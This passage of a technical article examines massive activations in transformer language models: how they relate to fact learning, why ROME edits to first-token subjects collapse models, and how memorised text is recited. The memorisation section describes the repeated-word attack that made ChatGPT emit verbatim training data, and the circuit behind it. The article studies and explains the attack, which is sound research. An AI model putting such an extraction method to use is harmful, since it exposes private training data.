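None of these studies measured both massive activations and factual knowledge in the same training run. Gallego-Feliciano et al. and McClendon et al. didn't test factual knowledge, and Zucchet et al. didn't measure massive activations. Step counts can't be compared across the studies because the models and data were too different.

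If massive activations appeared just as the plateau ended, they might have helped the attention heads find the names, for example by giving idle heads an attention sink. But the two changes could equally have happened at about the same time for unrelated reasons. Many quantities rise during training, so two curves rising together are weak evidence that one depends on the other.

The order in which a model learns facts and develops massive activations could be more informative. If it learned facts before it had any massive activations, it didn't need them to learn those facts. The opposite order would be harder to interpret. Massive activations could appear first simply because they are quicker to learn, since training on any text favors an attention sink, while a fact about one person appears only occasionally.

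An experiment with invented biographies could test whether learning facts is tied to the emergence of massive activations. Doubling the number of people should nearly double the length of the plateau. If massive activations still appeared at the same step, their timing would be largely independent of when the model learns facts. Researchers could also train the same model with gated attention and a cap of 10 on its hidden state. If it learned the biographies as quickly and completely as a gated model without the cap, massive activations would not be necessary for learning facts.

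Zucchet and colleagues unintentionally ran a similar experiment when they replaced attention with recurrent blocks, which carry a running summary of the text and have no attention weights that must add up to 1. They found the same three phases. Such a model doesn't need an ordinary attention sink, though it could still have large activations for other reasons. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that a model with only linear attention, a related design, had no massive activations but still had outlier features and a peak of 510.

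## Why can editing a fact about the first word break a model?

If a feed-forward block stores facts, changing its weights should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues used this idea to build Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact at a time. It works on most facts, but in 2024 researchers found that certain edits ruined the whole model. In most cases, the edited fact was about the first word of the prompt, where massive activations usually appear.

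### How ROME changes a fact

ROME edits one feed-forward block. In GPT-2 XL this is the block in layer 18 of 48, which Meng and colleagues chose because causal tracing had pointed to the middle layers. Meng and colleagues call the vector of match strengths inside the block a key, k, and the block's output a value, v, so the second weight matrix, W, acts as a store in which v = Wk. (These are not the keys and values of attention.)

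Suppose that someone wants a model to place Krasnodar in Poland. ROME takes the key at the last token of the name. The key depends somewhat on the preceding text, so ROME puts about 20 short random texts in front of the name and averages the results. To find a new value, v*, it adjusts the block's output at that token until the model predicts "Poland", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Krasnodar is a". It then updates the matrix:

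W_new = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Wk is the block's current output, so v* − Wk is the correction it needs. C is the sum of kkᵀ over many other keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the update away from directions that are common in ordinary text, which protects other facts. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The numerator is a column times a row, which gives a matrix, and the denominator is a row times a column, which gives a single number. All rows of the numerator are multiples of one row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying W_new by k cancels the denominator and gives exactly v*.

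Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After editing, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the right answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model generated text that placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica.

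### Edits that ruin a model

These averages hid a rare but severe failure. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make each of the 21,919 edits in CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' set of false facts, on a fresh copy of the model. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity rose above 1,000. Single edits caused collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for LLaMA2-7B, less than 0.4% of the edits to each model.

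In the worst case, GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose from 68 to about 180,000, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 44.6% to zero. The usual check for side effects, a few unrelated questions put to the model, could miss such damage entirely. After an edit that changed the manufacturer of Apple's software Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL got a perfect score on that check, although its perplexity was 6,275.

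In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the harmful edits were mostly about a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft", "Canada" or "Arthur". Yang and colleagues had a language model write 1,392 more false facts of this kind, and 469 of them, about a third, made GPT-2 XL collapse. In LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, the subjects of the harmful edits were usually names that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." and "Joe Garagiola Sr."

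### Two keys for one subject

Two groups independently traced the collapse to the program that carried out the edits. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used two different keys for the same subject. One was the average over random prefixes, k_p. The other was the key from the original prompt without a prefix, k_u. The program actually computed

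W_new = W + (v* − Wk_u)(C⁻¹k_p)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k_p)ᵀk_u)

Multiplying W_new by k_u still gives v*, so the edit succeeds on the prompt it was made for, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed. For most subjects the two keys are similar, so the difference hardly matters. But if they are very different, the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes enormous.

A store with two-number keys and one-number values is enough to see the effect. Let W be (1, 0), let the new value be 5, and ignore C. Suppose that the prefixed key of "China" is (3, 0.04). If the unprefixed key is the same, the denominator is about 9, the store currently returns 3, and the update is

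(5 − 3) × (3, 0.04) / 9 ≈ (0.67, 0.01)

Now suppose that "China" is the first token and that its unprefixed key is (0, 1). The denominator is 3 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.04, the store currently returns 0, and the update is

(5 − 0) × (3, 0.04) / 0.04 = (375, 5)

The store returns 5 for "China", as intended. But the same matrix handles every other token, so a token with the key (1, 1), which used to get 1, now gets 381.

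The measured denominators are about as far apart as in this example:

| Model | Average denominator, harmful edits | Average denominator, other edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.04 | 9.60 |
| GPT-J | 0.04 | 12.78 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.01 | 2.63 |

Yang and colleagues also report the average size of the numerator, which differed much less. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator suggests that harmful updates were about 500 times as large as normal ones in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and about 70 times as large in LLaMA2-7B.

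The formula may also explain why the damage is so general. The update adds a multiple of the same vector, v* − Wk_u, to each token's output. If the multiples are huge, that vector will dominate the hidden states of most tokens, and later blocks will hardly be able to distinguish those tokens. This would fit an example from Gupta and colleagues, in which a ruined model repeated one word over and over.

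### Is the first position to blame?

Yang and colleagues plotted the keys of GPT-2 XL and found that the unprefixed keys from harmful edits lay far from the prefixed ones. First tokens in randomly chosen harmless prompts had the same abnormal keys. When they put random text in front of the harmful prompts, the subjects' keys became normal. So the abnormality comes from being in the first position, not from the particular fact or from editing.

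LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did not collapse after the edits that had broken GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, because they add a start token before the text, so the subject is never the first token. When the start token was removed, they collapsed too.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with new examples. An edit about "Sri Lanka" at the start of a prompt did no harm, because the name has more than one token and so its last token isn't the first in the prompt. An edit about "Germany" in the middle of a prompt also did no harm. But an edit that changed China's location to Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, multiplied perplexity by 50.

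Yang and colleagues tested whether the model's encoding of position causes the problem by giving the first token the position of the second and, in a separate test, giving the second token the position of the first. They removed the start token from LLaMA2-7B for both tests. The table shows the average perplexity after editing a subject in each place.

| Model | Subject first | Subject first, with second position | Subject second | Subject second, with first position |
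|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19,878 | 1,398 | 69 | 39,715 |
| GPT-J | 28,835 | 26,978 | 49 | 49 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 67,437 | 72,693 | 33 | 2,105 |

Position matters a great deal in GPT-2 XL, which adds a learned position vector directly to the hidden state. GPT-J and LLaMA2-7B use rotary encoding, which only affects attention scores. All of the first token's attention goes to itself regardless of the score, so it is unsurprising that the swap did not help in those two models.

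Even in GPT-2, position encoding is only part of the explanation. Kaul and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 without any position encoding, and the first token still received the most attention in 20% of the pairs of head and query token they examined, compared with 33% in a model with position encoding. Yang and colleagues suspect that the causal mask is responsible, because they found no abnormal first token in the encoder of T5-3B, where tokens can attend in both directions.

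### How well do the repairs work?

The simplest fix is to use the same key throughout the formula. The next table shows each version applied to the worked example, with "China" as the first token.

| Keys in the formula | Change to W | Output for "China" first | Output for "China" later | Output for the other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Both (original program) | (375, 5) | 5 | 1,128 | 381 |
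| Prefixed only | (0.67, 0.01) | 0.01 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Unprefixed only | (0, 5) | 5 | 3.2 | 6 |

When Yang and colleagues used the prefixed key throughout, none of the formerly harmful edits caused a collapse. The highest perplexity after any of them was 70.7 in GPT-2 XL, 51.8 in GPT-J and 33.2 in LLaMA2-7B, close to the values for the unedited models. But most of the edits no longer worked, as expected from the example, and only 5% succeeded in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in LLaMA2-7B. They failed because the repaired program had stored the new fact under the ordinary key, while the test prompt, which began with the subject, produced the abnormal one.

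When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix in front of the test prompts as well, success rose to 100%, 100% and 91%. The edits still carried over poorly to reworded prompts. In GPT-2 XL, they carried over in 17% of the formerly harmful cases, compared with 42% of the others.

Gupta and colleagues tried both repairs on 5,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J. They combined three measures into one score out of 100: whether the edit worked, whether it still worked when the prompt was reworded, and how it affected similar subjects.

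| Version | Edits made separately | All 5,000 made in turn to one model |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 89.3 | 57.5 |
| Prefixed key only | 92.2 | 80.2 |
| Unprefixed key only | 91.4 | 75.6 |

The repairs matter most when a model receives many edits, because a single harmful edit ruins the model for all the others. The first column hardly reflects the problem with first tokens, since very few of the edits have a subject that is the first token. That is probably why Gupta and colleagues saw a success rate of 99.7% with the prefixed key, while Yang and colleagues, who looked only at the difficult cases, saw most of them fail. The two groups may also have measured success differently.

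The denominator can be close to zero because one key is very short or because the two keys point in unrelated directions. If the first token's key were very short, using the unprefixed key throughout would still require a huge update. Gupta and colleagues saw no sudden collapse when they did this, so the mismatch in direction is more likely to be the problem.

### Are massive activations behind the abnormal key?

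Yang and colleagues never measured massive activations. They measured only the key and left open why it is abnormal at the first token.

Massive activations would explain this well in GPT-2 XL. Sun and colleagues found that they emerge in the model's early layers, as they do in other language models. They should therefore be present by layer 18, and after normalisation different first words should enter the feed-forward block as nearly the same vector. The keys of these first words should then be close to one another and far from the keys of other tokens.

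Yang and colleagues found this pattern. In the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens lay on average 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. The two groups were about equally spread until layer 8, after which the keys of first tokens quickly drew together. The distances aren't scaled by the length of the keys, so shorter keys could account for part of the difference. GPT-J showed the same change before its edited layer, which is layer 6 according to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). But Sun and colleagues did not examine GPT-J, so the order of events in that model is less certain.

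One finding seems to count against this explanation. The keys of first tokens did not cluster in LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, all of which have massive activations. Yang and colleagues concluded that the clustering was unrelated to the collapse. However, they don't state whether they removed the start token for this measurement. If they left it in and measured the first word after it, they were measuring the second token, which should have had an ordinary key.

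The harmful edits in LLaMA2-7B are better evidence for a connection, although Yang and colleagues set them aside as an isolated phenomenon. The subjects of these edits end in a full stop, and the first full stop in a text is a spike token in LLaMA2-7B, even when the text begins with a start token. In "Joe Garagiola Sr. plays", the subject's last token is the first full stop. Judging from the examples that Gupta and colleagues print, such as "On this day.", most of the random prefixes also end in a full stop. With such a prefix, the full stop after "Sr" is the second and should have no massive activations. The key computed without a prefix would then come from a spike token and the key computed with one from an ordinary token, as happens when the subject is the first word in GPT-2 XL. LLaMA2-7B's edited layer, the sixth, also comes after its step-up block in layer 2.

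This would also explain why the same edits did no harm in GPT-2 XL and Mistral-7B. In GPT-2 models, only the first token is a spike token. In Mistral-7B, Oh and colleagues found that the first full stop loses its massive activations when a start token comes before it. Perplexity never rose by as much as one point in either model after the edits, and its highest values were 68.9 in GPT-2 XL and 52.2 in Mistral-7B.

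Nobody appears to have tested directly whether massive activations cause the collapse. Researchers could cap the first token's massive activations before the edited layer in GPT-2 XL, then run the faulty program. If the key became normal and the edit harmless, massive activations would be the cause. A simpler test would be to put another full stop earlier in the LLaMA2-7B prompts and see whether the collapse disappeared.

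### What do the edits reveal about stored facts?

The collapse was a fault of the editing tool, because using the same key throughout prevents it without any other change to the model. The faulty update destroyed a matrix that every token uses. The collapse is therefore not evidence that massive activations hold facts, or that a model's other knowledge depends on what it has stored about "China".

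Even a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact. Before an edit, Benz and colleagues found that the first hint of South Africa as Elon Musk's birthplace appeared among GPT-2 XL's ten most likely next words at layer 39. After they changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. According to *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to promoting the new answer after an edit, both in GPT-2 XL and in LLaMA2-7B. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a mask that restores the original answer by disabling selected weights in an edited model. Edits therefore seem to override a stored fact more than replace it.

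The edits that failed after the repair are more informative. If GPT-2 XL usually can't retrieve a fact stored under the ordinary key of "China" when "China" is the first token, then it can't rely on that key at layer 18 to complete a prompt such as "China is located on the continent of". It must retrieve the fact some other way, perhaps in earlier layers or at a later token. Storing the fact under the key that "China" has as the first token would cause a different problem. First-token keys are so similar that an edit changing China's continent to Antarctica might also change France's whenever "France" was the first word.

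## Do massive activations play a part in reciting memorised text?

The most direct link between massive activations and memorised text comes from a fault in chat models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to repeat a single word indefinitely. It repeated the word several hundred times, then began producing other text. Much of this was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied word for word from training data. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages for about $200, the longest over 4,000 characters. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which retells the experiment, the method made ChatGPT emit training text 150 times as often as in normal use.

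### Why a run of identical words looks like a first word

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the drift to the circuit that produces massive activations at the first token. In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, copies of a repeated "the" received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. The norms of their hidden states also grew with each repetition until they roughly matched that of the start token.

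The circuit has two stages. In the first attention block of LLaMA2-7B, a token's query and key are nearly perpendicular, so heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, which makes its output distinctive. A single unit in the next feed-forward block can distinguish first tokens from all others. In the second stage, a few units in the step-up block respond to this signal and produce the massive activations.

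Yona and colleagues found those units by ranking candidates by how much each added to the start token's hidden state, then setting the top ones to zero. This shrank the long hidden states at both the start token and the repeated words. The units were 7890 and 10411 in LLaMA2-7B, 198 and 2427 in Llama-3-8B, and 7310 and 8572 in Mistral-7B. Oh and colleagues had already found 7890, 7310 and the Llama-3 pair when they searched for massive weights.

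Repeated words set off the same units because the average of identical value vectors is that same vector, so a head's output is the same as at a first token. Other words at the start of the prompt prevent an exact match, but their influence fades. Suppose that k other tokens come first, followed by n copies of a word with the value vector v. If the head gives the other tokens the weights a_1 to a_k, then

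output − v = a_1 (v_1 − v) + … + a_k (v_k − v)

None of these weights can exceed exp(δ) / n, where δ depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. If no value vector is longer than r, then

‖output − v‖ ≤ 2 r k exp(δ) / n

Yona and colleagues prove that the hidden state of the last copy converges in this way through every layer. If there were ten opening tokens and every token had the same attention score, the opening tokens would receive 14% of the attention after 64 copies and 1% after 1,000.

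When Kiya and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B 64 identical tokens, massive activations appeared at every position. When they made the second or third token different, massive activations appeared only before that token. If attention were spread equally, the different token would receive less than 2% of it at the end of the prompt, so some heads must give that token much more attention than the rest. This is consistent with heads that attend more to other tokens, although Yona and colleagues found that exact behaviour only in LLaMA2. The prompt experiments gave less consistent results in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B.

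When a prompt opens with ordinary text, a word must therefore be repeated many times to produce the effect: about 450 in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Some words, such as "dust", did not produce sinks in LLaMA2. The proof only guarantees convergence as the number of copies grows without limit, so these words may need more copies than fit in the model's context.

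### A repair that changes one unit

Yona and colleagues used the circuit to design a fix for LLaMA2-7B. While the model reads the prompt, the fix saves the value of unit 7890 at the second token, which is not normally a spike token. It then sets the unit to that value at every later token, including those the model generates. The first token keeps its massive activations, so the model keeps its usual attention sink.

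With the patch, the model went on repeating the word instead of drifting. Yona and colleagues show this only with examples and give no success rate. They did measure the side effects in three models:

| Test | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.81 → 29.93 | 41.20 → 42.17 | 53.41 → 52.58 |
| HellaSwag | 56.97 → 56.95 | 57.12 → 57.13 | 56.23 → 55.75 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.21 → 29.38 | 34.15 → 34.39 | 53.37 → 52.26 |
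| WinoGrande | 69.93 → 69.93 | 68.98 → 69.06 | 69.30 → 68.82 |
| ARC | 41.89 → 42.15 | 43.52 → 43.34 | 50.17 → 49.66 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, though Mistral-7B did slightly worse on all five tests.

LLaMA2-7B's MMLU score is also evidence about the recall of stored facts. In this model, the first full stop or line break is normally a spike token too. The patch holds unit 7890 at an ordinary value there, which should remove or greatly reduce the token's massive activations. The patched model still answered exam questions as well as before, which suggests that it needs massive activations only at the first token. This inference is indirect because Yona and colleagues didn't report the full stop's hidden state and the patch didn't change unit 10411.

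### Does the leaked text come from the massive activations?

The experiments support the view that massive activations derail a model's normal output, rather than hold the text it then recites. The same few units give the hidden states of first tokens and repeated words unusually large norms. In the published examples, controlling one of these units stopped the model from drifting into recitation without harming its other abilities. A success rate over many prompts would make this evidence much stronger.

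There is no comparable evidence for the second claim, and Yona and colleagues say it is still unclear how the leak occurs. The leak and the circuit were also found in different models. Outside researchers can't inspect ChatGPT's hidden states, and they can't compare the output of LLaMA models with their training data because Meta has not published it. For Pythia-12B, whose training data is public, Yona and colleagues give one example, a passage about 3D printing that paraphrases a website in the data. A paraphrase is not verbatim memorisation, and a model could write a general description of 3D printing without memorising any particular page.

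Massive activations also carry too little information to hold the text, since different spike tokens look nearly the same after normalisation, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found. Choosing one of 10,000 passages takes about 13 bits, and spelling one out takes far more. ChatGPT produced over 93% of the recovered passages only once, so very similar prompts led to thousands of different texts. Random sampling can determine which passage appears, but the passage's wording must come from the weights.

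Nasr and colleagues designed the method to make a chat model return to plain text prediction. Models without chat training recite text without being asked to repeat a word. In nine such models, between 0.03% and 0.85% of the generated tokens belonged to exact copies of web text at least 50 tokens long. Massive activations could help cause the return to plain prediction. Once the repeated words become spike tokens, normalisation shrinks their content so much that later blocks get almost no information from the prompt, as at the start of a new document.

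This explanation is untested. Researchers could check it in a model with public training data by comparing how often the model recites memorised text after drifting and from an empty prompt. Similar rates would suggest that drifting only causes the model to write freely.

### Recitation from the start of a document

Memorised text is often easiest to recover from its beginning, which might also suggest a role for the first token. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-style models on a mixture of web pages and book excerpts, repeating each excerpt a fixed number of times. They prompted the model with 8 billion weights with the first 50 tokens of 500 excerpts it had seen 128 times, and it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of them. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt came from slightly later in the excerpt. They conclude that models use the earliest tokens as anchors for retrieval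 and compare this to attention sinks.

Massive activations can't explain the drop by themselves. The first token of a prompt taken from later in an excerpt should also have massive activations, yet recall fails. Recall from the beginning still worked when Xu and colleagues hid the start token. This doesn't show that massive activations are unnecessary, because the next token probably became a spike token instead.

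*Apertus* (2025) reports no such sharp drop for the passages its models had memorised best, although the models' training included a measure against memorisation.

### Where earlier studies located memorised text

Studies from 2023 and 2024 looked for memorised text elsewhere in the network. Haviv and colleagues (2023) studied how models complete idioms. According to the summary in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025), early layers move the memorised token up the ranking of possible next words, and upper layers make the model more confident in it.

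Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, compared 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised with 12,422 that it had not. One attention head in an early layer stood out. It attended mainly to the rarest words in the prompt, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and word frequency, while most other heads in that layer favoured punctuation and common words. This head therefore attends little to the kinds of token where massive activations usually appear.

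Stoehr and colleagues also tried to make the model forget by training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. The average exact match fell from 50 tokens to about 27 on memorised paragraphs and to about 46 on other paragraphs. Training a random 0.1% of the weights had almost no effect on the memorised paragraphs.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found that recitation relies heavily on general language ability. Certain words in the prompt act as triggers, and their hidden states in the early layers encode some of the important words to come. The model fills in the rest as it would in any other text. In one experiment, they continued training a 160-million-weight model with its attention weights fixed. If a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model still memorised about 40 tokens of it, 80%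 as many as when all the weights could change. When only the attention weights could change, the model failed to memorise the passage. Feed-forward blocks therefore seem necessary for storing new text, while existing attention heads can retrieve much of it.

Lasy and colleagues later searched GPT-Neo 125M for the smallest set of connections that controls recitation. Disrupting 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, reduced the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to 12%. They suggest that a small circuit triggers recitation while the text is spread through the network. The circuit worked well when they replaced its values with those from carefully matched prompts, but much less well with zeros or averages, so it may not be the whole mechanism.

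### Recall and guessing

Some text that looks memorised is just easy to predict, such as a list of numbered lines in computer code. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether attention weights distinguish such text from text the model recalls. They trained small image-recognition networks on the attention patterns of three Pythia models, each pattern covering 64 tokens, to sort the texts into three classes: not memorised, guessed from the prompt, and recalled.

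The networks succeeded in every class, with a lowest F1 score of 89.0%, compared with 64.7% for an older scheme with four classes. The F1 score combines how many members of a class a network finds with how often it is right about them. Guessing showed up most clearly in the lower layers, as links between the prompt and similar words in the continuation, while recall showed up in the last layers, as links between neighbouring tokens. Dentan and colleagues also cite Menta and colleagues (2025), who reduced recitation by disabling attention blocks in the highest layers while preserving the model's overall performance.

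In many models, the last layers are also where step-down blocks cancel the massive activations. But the method could easily overlook an attention sink. To find what sets each class apart, Dentan and colleagues subtracted the parts of the pattern that pointed equally to the other classes. If the first token attracts the same attention in recalled text as in any other text, the subtraction removes that attention, even if the model can't recite anything without it. Causal tracing has the same weakness when used to study facts.

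### "Outlier heuristics" are something else

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer model on four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. The model learned to add correctly and also memorised the wrong answers. The paper's term "outlier heuristics" refers to small changes in ordinary activations, not to massive activations.

For example, the model memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the correct sum is 7564. On this sum, one feed-forward unit had a value of 2.07 in an earlier copy of the model that had not yet memorised the wrong answers, and 0.18 in the final model. The unit behaved much as before on most other sums, and the "outlier" is this exception to its usual pattern. Both values are tiny compared with a massive activation, and they belong to a unit inside a feed-forward block rather than a channel of the hidden state.

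When Du and colleagues restored the earlier values in the upper feed-forward blocks, the model largely lost the memorised answers but could still add. This shows that a network can memorise an exception by slightly adjusting the units it already uses. However, the memorised answers were wrong answers to sums, and a network may memorise long passages of text differently.

### The missing comparison

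No published study appears to have compared massive activations on memorised and unmemorised text. In the closest study, *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) examined 20 models with known training data. They added random noise to the hidden states at the first layer and compared the model's later internal states with those from a normal run. The two sets of states became more similar again in later layers, but less so for memorised text. The computations behind recitation therefore seem more easily disrupted than those behind ordinary prediction. The noise affected every channel, so the test can't show whether massive activations have any special role.

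Researchers could make a direct comparison using the same models. They would need to record massive activations at later tokens, along with the attention those tokens receive, because the first token's massive activations are identical for any two passages that begin with the same token.

Researchers comparing memorised text with other text would also have to match the passages by type. In Pythia-12B, Chen, Han and Miyao found that 74% of memorised passages were highly structured text such as code, and only 9% were free text. Code is full of punctuation and line breaks, which are often spike tokens. Without matching, researchers could find more massive activations in memorised text simply because more of it is code.

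To settle the question, researchers could replace all the massive activations with their averages over unrelated text and count how many passages the model still recites. If it recited as many as before, it would not need any passage-specific information from the massive activations. A drop would be harder to interpret, because small errors compound over a long recitation. If the average probability of each correct token fell from 99% to 98%, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row would fall from about 61% to 36%. Researchers would therefore need to compare the drop with the one caused by another change to the hidden state that raises perplexity on ordinary text by the same amount.
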